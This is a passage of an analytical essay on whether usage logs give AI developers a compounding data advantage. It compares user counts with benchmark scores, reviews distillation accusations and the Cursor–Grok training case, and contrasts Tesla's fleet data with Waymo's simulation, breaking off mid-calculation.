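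In an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that Meta was collecting too much similar data. He said variety is "far more important than a high volume of the same thing", which training effectively reduces to a single example, and gave this as the reason Meta let more people opt out. The explanation is convenient, since Meta was also under pressure from the petition, but it fits the theory about rare cases. Thousands of people who use the same few tools in similar ways will soon repeat one another. AgentNet's recordings covered far more applications, which may be partly why adding more of them kept helping.

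### What the spending shows about usage data

Developers' spending suggests that logs leave important gaps. If logs were a good substitute for environments and expert work, the companies with the most logs should need to buy the least. But Kourabi and Patel think that OpenAI, which has one of the largest collections of user conversations, spends more on training data than Anthropic and many other labs. Mercor's sales also roughly tripled between February and November 2026, while agent use was growing.

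This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI also has more money than most of its rivals and runs more projects at once. And more usage could increase demand for bought tasks. If a company sees in its logs that an agent keeps failing at expense reports, it may order a thousand expense report tasks from a supplier such as Mercor. The purchase would appear in Mercor's accounts, but the usage data that prompted it would not.

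The main weakness in treating spending as evidence is that a company's own logs cost it very little to collect, so it will use all the ones it finds helpful without ever receiving a bill. At most, spending on tasks shows that another dollar spent on them is worth at least a dollar after the company has already used its logs. It doesn't show how much worse the agent would be without the logs.

Developers may also give up revenue or risk losing goodwill to get logs, and neither looks like spending on data. A developer may offer a free or discounted plan partly to record how people use its agent. GitHub risked annoying its individual users when it decided to train on their data by default.

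Privacy limits in business terms often prevent a developer from training on the sessions that would be most useful for long professional tasks. If the developer then pays lawyers and accountants to recreate similar work, it may be buying a substitute for usage data that it already holds but can't train on. OpenAI's request for contractors' past work looks a lot like this. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises". This is a sales pitch, but it is probably true.

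Google's product managers can also see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs and Sheets, according to Kourabi and Patel, who expect Google to train Gemini on this behaviour eventually. They think internal politics is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Meanwhile, Google's researchers buy environments for coding and computer use.

Some spending has more to do with rivals than with data quality. An exclusive task costs four to five times as much as a shared one but teaches a model the same amount, so most of the price pays for keeping it from competitors. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, several labs mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for. Kourabi and Patel also think that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies partly to make them compete on price, and that investors end up subsidising the product.

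Fashion probably drives some of the buying. Many startups entered this market at about the same time, and buggy copies of websites are common. But labs have kept buying for several quarters and increased their orders, and they test what they buy by training on it. I doubt they would keep paying if the tasks didn't improve their models.

Tasks, copies of websites and experts' hours all have market prices, but logs of agent sessions do not, because they are rarely sold separately. The closest thing to a price for them is what SpaceX paid for Cursor, and that deal also included a product, its engineers and its customers.

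## Strong agents with few users, large user bases without the best agents

Another way to judge how much usage data contributes is to compare developers. If usage data were decisive, the developers with the most users should have the most capable models, and those with few users should fall steadily further behind.

### Users and scores

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index measures general ability, so it is an indirect guide to how capable agents are. But when Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length that METR measures.

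Because scores shift between editions, the table takes every score from Epoch AI's edition of early September 2026 and shows each developer's best model released by 2 August. The user figures are less comparable. OpenAI counts weekly ChatGPT users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives a monthly count for Gemini, which makes Google's user base look larger by comparison. Anthropic disclosed only a customer count when it went public, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

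| Developer | Users | Best model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 billion a week (August 2026), 1.2 billion (late September) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Google | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
| Meta | Billions across its apps | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 |
| Anthropic | About 40 million customers (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
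| Moonshot | No comparable figure | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| DeepSeek | No comparable figure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 |
| Z.ai | No comparable figure | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

None of the three Chinese developers is likely to have an audience close to ChatGPT's, at least outside China. The table leaves out Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops open-weight models, for lack of a score from the same edition.

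A company's number of users is a poor predictor of how well its best model scores. Anthropic has about one customer for every 30 people who use ChatGPT each week, yet its best model is level with OpenAI's. Google's best model scored slightly below Moonshot's, and Meta's was level with DeepSeek's.

The rankings also change quickly. On 28 October Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 points and took first place on a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026) reports that only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use it at first. Google's user base had not changed much since August, so something else must explain most of the jump.

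The simple flywheel model, in which an agent's quality is proportional to its data raised to the power a, can be used to estimate how large an effect the table could reveal. Suppose data is proportional to the number of users, and quality is the length of task an agent can finish. With a = 0.5, the value at which the loop just sustains itself, having 30 times as many users would let OpenAI's agents finish tasks 5.5 times as long as Anthropic's. That is a lead of about 12 ECI points, but OpenAI is actually 0.8 points behind, which is good evidence against a = 0.5. With a = 0.05, the predicted lead is only 1.2 points. The intervals extend about 3 points either way, so a lead that small would be undetectable, and the comparison is almost no evidence against this value.

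### How far behind the open models are

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a fair test of whether developers with fewer users are losing ground. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. For the period since January 2026, its estimate was four months, or 8 points.

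The same edition of the index that supplied the scores above allows a longer comparison. This table sets strong open-weight models against the best closed model available on the day each one came out:

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Best closed model at the time | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 2.7 |
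| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 5.2 |

For a year and a half the gap mostly widened, as the flywheel argument predicts. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling, in January 2025 the closed leader could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as DeepSeek-R1 could, and in June 2026 more than four times as long as GLM-5.2 could. A month later, Kimi K3 cut the advantage to about twofold. Between February 2025 and the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from 400 million to 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The gap doesn't seem to come from a self-reinforcing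 advantage in data, because one release could halve it, but one release isn't enough to show that the gap is closing for good.

The lag depends a lot on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a June version of Artificial Analysis's index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores well below GPT-5.4, and closed models first reached GLM-5.2's score about seven months before its release.

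Later measurements in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September and six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in October. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

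Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that open-model developers seem to tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed-model developers do. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen. But some private testers keep their questions secret by sending them to outside hosting companies, and a model's score would drop if the host served a degraded copy.

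Kimi K3 also does well on work that resembles an agent's job. It scored 53% on AutomationBench-AA, which tests automated workflows across business software, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis consider K3 and GLM-5.3 "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

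### Borrowing from a leader that has users

A small developer may have strong agents because it trained them on the outputs of a leading developer's models, which have many users. If those models gained some of their skill from usage logs, the small developer would be benefiting from the logs indirectly.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges:

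| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic believes they were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, and politically safe versions of sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces training examples in bulk. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics for RL. This would give a developer with few users full worked solutions and scores, which usage logs mostly lack.

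The evidence comes from Anthropic alone. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, payment and request records and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and uses the accusation to argue that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Fortune (2026) questions where the line falls between illicit distillation and standard industry practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

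These exchanges could be enough to affect capability. If each one was a single call to the model, Moonshot's 3.4 million would equal about 230,000 agent sessions of the median length in the Copilot data. SERA needed only about 8,000 examples to specialise a model in one repository.

But the alleged amounts don't match the results. MiniMax allegedly took the most by far, and its models released between February and June 2026 scored between 146.0 and 147.8 on the ECI. DeepSeek allegedly took the least, and its best model by the end of July scored 154.4. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic could only count the traffic it caught, but the number of exchanges with Claude evidently didn't determine which of the three did best. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also scored about 2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest Claude model on the index when Anthropic published its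 accusation, although their intervals overlap. Moonshot may have learned from newer outputs since then, but copying through the accounts that Anthropic described is unlikely to fully explain Kimi K3's score.

Distillation weakens the inference that strong agents can do without usage data altogether, because an agent distilled from another may benefit indirectly from the other agent's users. It also counts against the claim that usage data shuts rivals out, since a rival could get some of the benefit by paying for API access or breaking the terms of service.

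### API and coding traffic

Consumer counts may be the wrong measure. Most of ChatGPT's billion users ask short questions, and a thousand of them may provide less agent training data than one company that runs Claude on its code all day.

By this measure Anthropic's position looks less surprising. Mediasat puts its latest quarterly revenue at $17 billion, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Revenue measures data only indirectly, since prices differ, but Anthropic's models may well do more paid agent work than OpenAI's.

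This supports the flywheel argument only if Anthropic can learn from that work. Its standard terms in 2025 barred it from training on business and API content, and a few large buyers account for much of its traffic. The top five brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its staff can still learn where the agent fails from customers' complaints.

Google's traffic counts against this objection. By October its API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, roughly the weekly total from the breakdown of the Copilot sample. In the summer Google's API was probably already handling more than 20 billion tokens a minute, yet Google's best model scored lower than Moonshot's.

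### Users follow capability

People also move to whichever agent is best, so a correlation between users and capability could come entirely from customers' choices. A developer that improved its models by other means would attract more users, and the table would look the same as if the users' logs had improved the models.

Anthropic's history fits this reading. Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, scored 126.5 on the ECI, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 at 126.2. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, while ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by that November. Most of Anthropic's revenue came after that model, with $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

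If that usage had then greatly improved the models, Anthropic should have pulled steadily ahead of OpenAI, because its business grew much faster than ChatGPT's audience. Instead, its best model was 1.2 points ahead of OpenAI's in June 2024, 5.6 points behind in August 2025 and 0.8 points ahead in June 2026. But OpenAI's usage was also growing, and other things changed, so this is weak evidence at best.

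A new model can also win users before anyone has trained on their sessions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon grew three and a half times faster in its first week than use of Gemini 3 had, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. MiniMax, one of the alleged distillers, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the release.

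### Computing power

A company with more users has more revenue to spend on chips, so it can train larger models and run more RL even if it learns nothing from its usage logs. This produces the compounding advantage expected from a data flywheel, but through revenue rather than usage data.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Infobae reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips.

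Differences in computing power could account for much of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, eleven times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored 1.8 points lower. Moonshot's shortage of users can explain at most a small part of that difference, and may explain none of it after accounting for computing power.

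This confounder can also hide a benefit from usage data. Meta spends heavily on computing and has billions of users, but its best model was no better than DeepSeek's. Perhaps Meta's usage data didn't help because its users mostly scroll and post, or perhaps it did help but Meta's other choices set it back more. The scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Following is easier than leading

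According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from an American company, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. A developer that is behind already knows which skills are achievable, can read about some of the leaders' methods and can check its progress against their products. The leader has to find out what to train next, and a large stream of user requests and complaints may be most useful for that. If so, the leader's usage logs would also help the followers, a few months later.

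METR estimates that the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every 131 days, which implies that an agent four months behind the leader can handle tasks only about half as long. This is a serious difference for a company that delegates whole projects, and it helps explain why customers still pay Anthropic and OpenAI when good open models cost far less to run.

The comparison shows that a developer can build near-frontier agents without a huge user base of its own. Moonshot got within about 5 points of the leader in July 2026, and Anthropic matched OpenAI in early 2024 with a tiny fraction as many users. Moonshot's result is weaker evidence because its models may have gained something from Claude's users through distillation, but distillation is a much less plausible explanation for Anthropic's result.

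It is still quite possible that usage data makes a useful contribution. An extra 3 ECI points would let an agent finish tasks about 1.5 times as long, which customers would notice. But a comparison of seven companies could not detect a gain of that size, because the companies also differ in chips, staff and training methods, and each score has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 3 points.

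## A test case: Cursor's data and the Grok models

A developer with plenty of computing power that suddenly gained a large supply of agent logs would provide a better test than a comparison between companies. Something close to this happened in 2026, when SpaceX got access to Cursor's data and then bought Cursor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had already merged with his AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models and took the name SpaceXAI in July.

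xAI had computing power to spare, and leased some of it to Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its models were a weaker point. In June, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that Grok 4 ranked behind models from more than ten competitors, and Semafor noted that Grok had historically trailed its rivals on coding. Semafor predicted that Cursor's "vast swaths of data" would help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

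xAI had once had plenty of traffic of its own. The investor Tunguz reports that Grok models handled nearly 6 trillion tokens a week in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. That rivalled Anthropic and OpenAI, but by April 2026 it had fallen by 90%. It is unclear whether xAI could train on this traffic, so the fall says little about the value of logs. It does show how quickly users of an AI model can leave.

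### From partnership to purchase

Quartz (2026) reports that the partnership announced in April combined Cursor's product with SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer, and that SpaceX took an option to buy Cursor. Onyx Digital's *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, a blogger's reading of SpaceX's filings, adds that the companies signed a computing agreement at the same time. Under it, SpaceX would supply Cursor with chips, and the two would improve existing models, including Grok, and develop new ones.

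IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) covers the June agreement, and tbreak gives the dates of the purchase. The main events of 2026 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Partnership, computing agreement and option to buy |
| 25 May | Musk announces that a larger Grok base model has finished training, with Cursor data added |
| 16 June | SpaceX exercises its option, at $60 billion in stock |
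| 8 July | Grok 4.5 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 |
| 14 August | The purchase closes |
| September | Grok 4.7 |

SpaceXAI therefore trained Grok on Cursor's data before SpaceX owned Cursor, under an agreement between the companies. The $60 billion price, about 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue of roughly $2.6 billion, is a poor measure of what the logs were worth, because SpaceXAI could train on them without the purchase. The price also covered the product, the staff and control over who else could use the data.

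### What the companies disclosed about the data

Cursor and SpaceXAI have both confirmed that Grok 4.5 was trained on Cursor's data. According to a staff post on Cursor's forum, *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the companies started with a newly pretrained model and "then continued on trillions of tokens of Cursor data". Musk had described the same stage in May, writing that "a lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training". So most of the data went into midtraining, before SFT and RL.

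SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses more careful language, referring in a footnote to supplemental training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data to improve coding and agentic performance". The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has nearly the same footnote, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, confirms that the newer model's additional data included Cursor workflow data. None of these documents gives the amount of Cursor data used for Grok 4.6. Cursor's announcement of Grok 4.7 doesn't mention usage data.

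Using these logs in midtraining makes sense. Grok 4.5 didn't exist yet, so other models produced the agent's side of the sessions. This made the data entirely off-policy, which makes them hard to use for RL, but they can still train a model to predict text.

It is unclear how much of the "trillions of tokens" came from real usage. Cursor says the data let the model learn from existing software as well as from developers working with agents, so some of it may be ordinary code. Onyx Digital points out that the filings don't specify whether the data included prompts, accepted and rejected edits, or the private code of business customers. The total is probably much larger than the 300 billion tokens of traces used to train ROME, but GitHub's Copilot sample contained about 6 trillion tokens a day.

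The sessions may also have contained answers from Claude and GPT models, which Cursor offers to its customers. If SpaceXAI kept those answers in the training data, part of any gain came from distillation. The public documents don't show whether this happened.

### Grok's scores and its rivals' progress

The best before-and-after comparison comes from GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis. Models use an agent's tools to produce documents and analyses, and judges compare the results in pairs to produce Elo ratings, as in chess. The table below compares Grok with the best rival available at the time. All scores come from the Grok 4.6 model card, and the last column is calculated from them with the usual Elo formula.

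| Time | Grok model | Score | Best rival | Score | Comparisons Grok would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Grok 4.3 | 1085 | Claude Fable 5 | 1741 | 2% |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 1526 | Claude Fable 5 | 1741 | 22% |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 1753 | Claude Opus 5 | 1849 | 37% |

Grok gained 668 points across the two releases, while the best rival score rose by 108. This rapid progress began with the first model trained on Cursor's data. But the biggest recorded gain is in office work, which Cursor's logs presumably cover much less thoroughly than programming. Some coding skill probably carries over, since an agent that can write and run code can use code to build a spreadsheet.

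Neither model card gives a coding score for Grok 4.3, so there is no equally good comparison for programming. The Grok 4.6 card does allow a comparison of the two newer models with their rivals:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE (integration work and diagnosing failures) | 53.6% | 56.4% | 48.0% | 45.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (repository issues) | 54.0% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
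| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 15.7% | 26.0% | – | 34.6% | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 (projects lasting hours) | 29.4% | 31.9% | 48.1% | 42.5% | 50.0% |

SWE-Marathon is the most relevant benchmark because its tasks can take hours and millions of tokens. Grok 4.6 scores 16 points below Kimi K3 on it, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is not known to have anything like Cursor's logs. On APEX-SWE, Grok 4.6 scores 8 points above Kimi K3. Usage data would produce this pattern if it helped with everyday engineering but did little for long tasks, though differences in RL could produce it too. Without the data, Grok might have done even worse on long tasks.

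Grok 4.5 looked stronger on the first version of SWE-Marathon. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 card ranked it first with 29.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 26.0%, and described it as "exceptionally capable" at long engineering tasks. On the revised version, 1.1, Grok 4.5 scored almost the same as before, but Opus 4.8 scored 48.8%, leaving Grok 4.5 19 points behind.

Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, is also a poor guide. Cursor admits that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on it because an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally gone into the model's training data. Cursor says it removed the copy for future models, but SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5's weights, so Grok 4.6 may have kept some of what Grok 4.5 learned from the copy. Grok 4.6 came first on CursorBench 3.2, with 70.8% at its highest effort setting. On the later CursorBench 4.0, at a lower setting, it scored 40.4%, slightly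 below GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.7%.

Two days after the release of Grok 4.6, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. He was speaking on a video call on the day SpaceX announced that its purchase of Cursor was complete, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. He may have said this to motivate his new employees, but the remark fits the results on long tasks better than the results on office work.

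### What else changed

SpaceXAI made many changes to Grok during these months. AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* reports that the new base model had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the Grok model then in use. Its pretraining data ended in January 2026, so SpaceXAI had probably planned the larger model before it made the April deal. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes the company as saying it used tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips and invested in filtering its data.

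Cursor also contributed its researchers and methods, including the system of agents that builds RL environments. These methods had already worked without Grok. Cursor's Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

In April, Cursor said that it wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", and that each increase in computing power had produced a considerably more capable model. Cursor was announcing a deal for computing power, so it had a reason to say this. Still, it already had access to its own logs, and it evidently expected more from extra chips than from extra use of the logs.

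SpaceXAI had the chips but few records of programmers working with agents, so the first few trillion tokens of such data may have helped it far more than the next few trillion would help Cursor. The jump from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is consistent with this, but a model three times as large and a better RL team could also explain it.

Grok 4.6 is a slightly clearer test, because SpaceXAI kept the same base model. Its 227-point gain on GDPval-AA v2 is close to the 238-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which is known to have used Cursor's data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* attributes the improvement to a longer supplemental training run that used model-generated data, high-quality engineering data and an improved optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Cursor then had Grok 4.5 write new SFT examples, filtered them with other models, and trained Grok 4.6 by RL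 on a wide range of tasks. The post doesn't mention usage data; only SpaceXAI's documents do.

The largest recent gain on long tasks came with Grok 4.7. Cursor reports that it scored 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of terminal work lasting several hours, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Part of the difference comes from a higher effort setting, and some presumably from the larger base model and longer RL run. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% on the same test, so Grok was still well behind.

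A copy of Grok 4.5 trained the same way except without Cursor's tokens would help separate these causes, but SpaceXAI hasn't published results for one.

### Confidential data and lost access

Combining the two companies also created data problems. In July, a researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was uploading entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the uploads could include passwords and proprietary code, and that SpaceXAI promised to delete them. A full repository is very useful for training because it supplies the starting point that ordinary logs lack, but it is also the data customers are least likely to agree to share.

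Cursor faced a different problem while developing a personal agent called Grok Bot for SpaceXAI before the purchase closed. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers had noticed a potential problem in the weeks before Grok Bot's August launch. An investigation alone doesn't establish that confidential data reached SpaceX or that SpaceXAI trained on it, but it shows how hard it is to keep data separate when two companies with different promises to their customers work on one product. Cursor claims more than 50,000 business customers, including 64% of the Fortune 500, and their accounts are the most likely to contain long professional tasks. If these customers come to doubt Cursor's promises, Cursor could lose its most useful source of data.

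OpenAI announced in late August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. IDC (2026) reports that OpenAI cited an earlier breach of contract by Twitter, which Musk also owned, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs in violation of its terms. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of misusing its models. The worry is that SpaceX, which now controls both Grok and Cursor, could distill OpenAI's models into Grok using the many answers that pass through Cursor.

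Losing OpenAI's models would make Cursor's future logs less valuable. Many programmers used Cursor because it let them choose among several developers' models, and some may leave if they have fewer to choose from. Cursor would also lose sessions in which a user gives up on one model and asks another to do the same job. The main thing logs lack is two attempts at the same task, and these sessions are one of the few ways ordinary usage produces them.

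## Self-driving cars: fleet data against simulation

Tesla was collecting data from its customers years before Cursor existed. It expects its software to learn to drive from the data of a huge fleet of ordinary cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a far smaller fleet with more sensors on each car, and does much more of its practice in simulation. Both companies have followed these approaches for about a decade. They must report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, so their results are easier to check than those of coding agents.

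### Clips from customers and simulated miles

More than a million Teslas have Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Carscoops reports. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Owners used it for more than 20 million miles a day in early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

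Most of those miles are driven straight on a clear road. Tesla's cars therefore run small programs called triggers, which save a clip when something unusual happens, such as the driver braking hard when the software would not have. Tesla labels the clips, retrains the model and runs the new version in customers' cars, where it makes predictions but does not control the car. When the predictions are wrong, engineers write new triggers and collect more clips.

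In 2021, Tesla was replacing radar with cameras. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said his team had used 221 triggers and seven rounds of silent testing to gather a million ten-second clips, which is only about 2,800 hours of driving. The fleet was valuable because it let Tesla select those clips from far more driving.

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they drive in areas that Waymo has mapped in detail. They meet fewer unusual events, so Waymo makes more use of each one. In an example from 2017, its engineers rebuilt a recorded left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Arizona in a simulator, then changed the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and added pedestrians and motorcyclists. By 2021 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation. It also stages events on a closed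 track, where employees have jumped out of portable toilets beside the road.

Each company uses both methods to some extent. Waymo trains on its own cars' logs, and in 2025 Tesla described a neural network that generates the video its cameras would have recorded if the car had steered differently.

### Driverless miles and crashes in late 2026

The figures below come mainly from the companies. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash data, and Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports Tesla's figures. The number of Waymo cities comes from DSHR's Blog (2026).

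| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with no responsible person in the car | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 3.1 million, 22 January to 18 October 2026 |
| Cities with driverless service | About 15 (August) | 6, in Texas and Florida (October) |
| Pace of data collection | Over 4 million driverless miles a week | Over 20 million supervised miles a day |
| Miles that customers have supervised | None | Over 10 billion |

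Tesla's driverless total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to a million on 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles for its robotaxis, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include miles with a supervisor aboard. Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver.

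Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The human rates exclude motorways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury because about a third of them aren't reported to the police. It doesn't do this for the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. But the comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars, and the cities where Waymo operates get almost no snow.

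An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also favours Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo did worse than human drivers in only one of the four markets, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), but it had driven little there by the end of the study's data in 2024. Waymo's own figures, which now cover 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

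Tesla's record is shorter and harder to interpret. Its robotaxis had 14 crashes in their first eight months in Austin, when they carried safety monitors, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimates that they drove 800,000 miles in that time, which gives a crash rate four times Tesla's estimate for human drivers and eight times NHTSA's. Both comparisons are probably too harsh, because robotaxi companies must report even light contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports, for example, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

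Tesla reports no injuries and no airbag deployments over the 3.1 million miles its robotaxis drove without staff aboard. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag crashes over the same distance. Tesla's injury count includes only collisions where the robotaxi made first contact, so the comparison is fair only if the human estimate has the same restriction. NHTSA is looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, though without any collisions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

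### How many miles a rare event takes

Fatal crashes are so rare that even these totals provide little evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, whose fatality rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than r, that chance must be at most 5%, so

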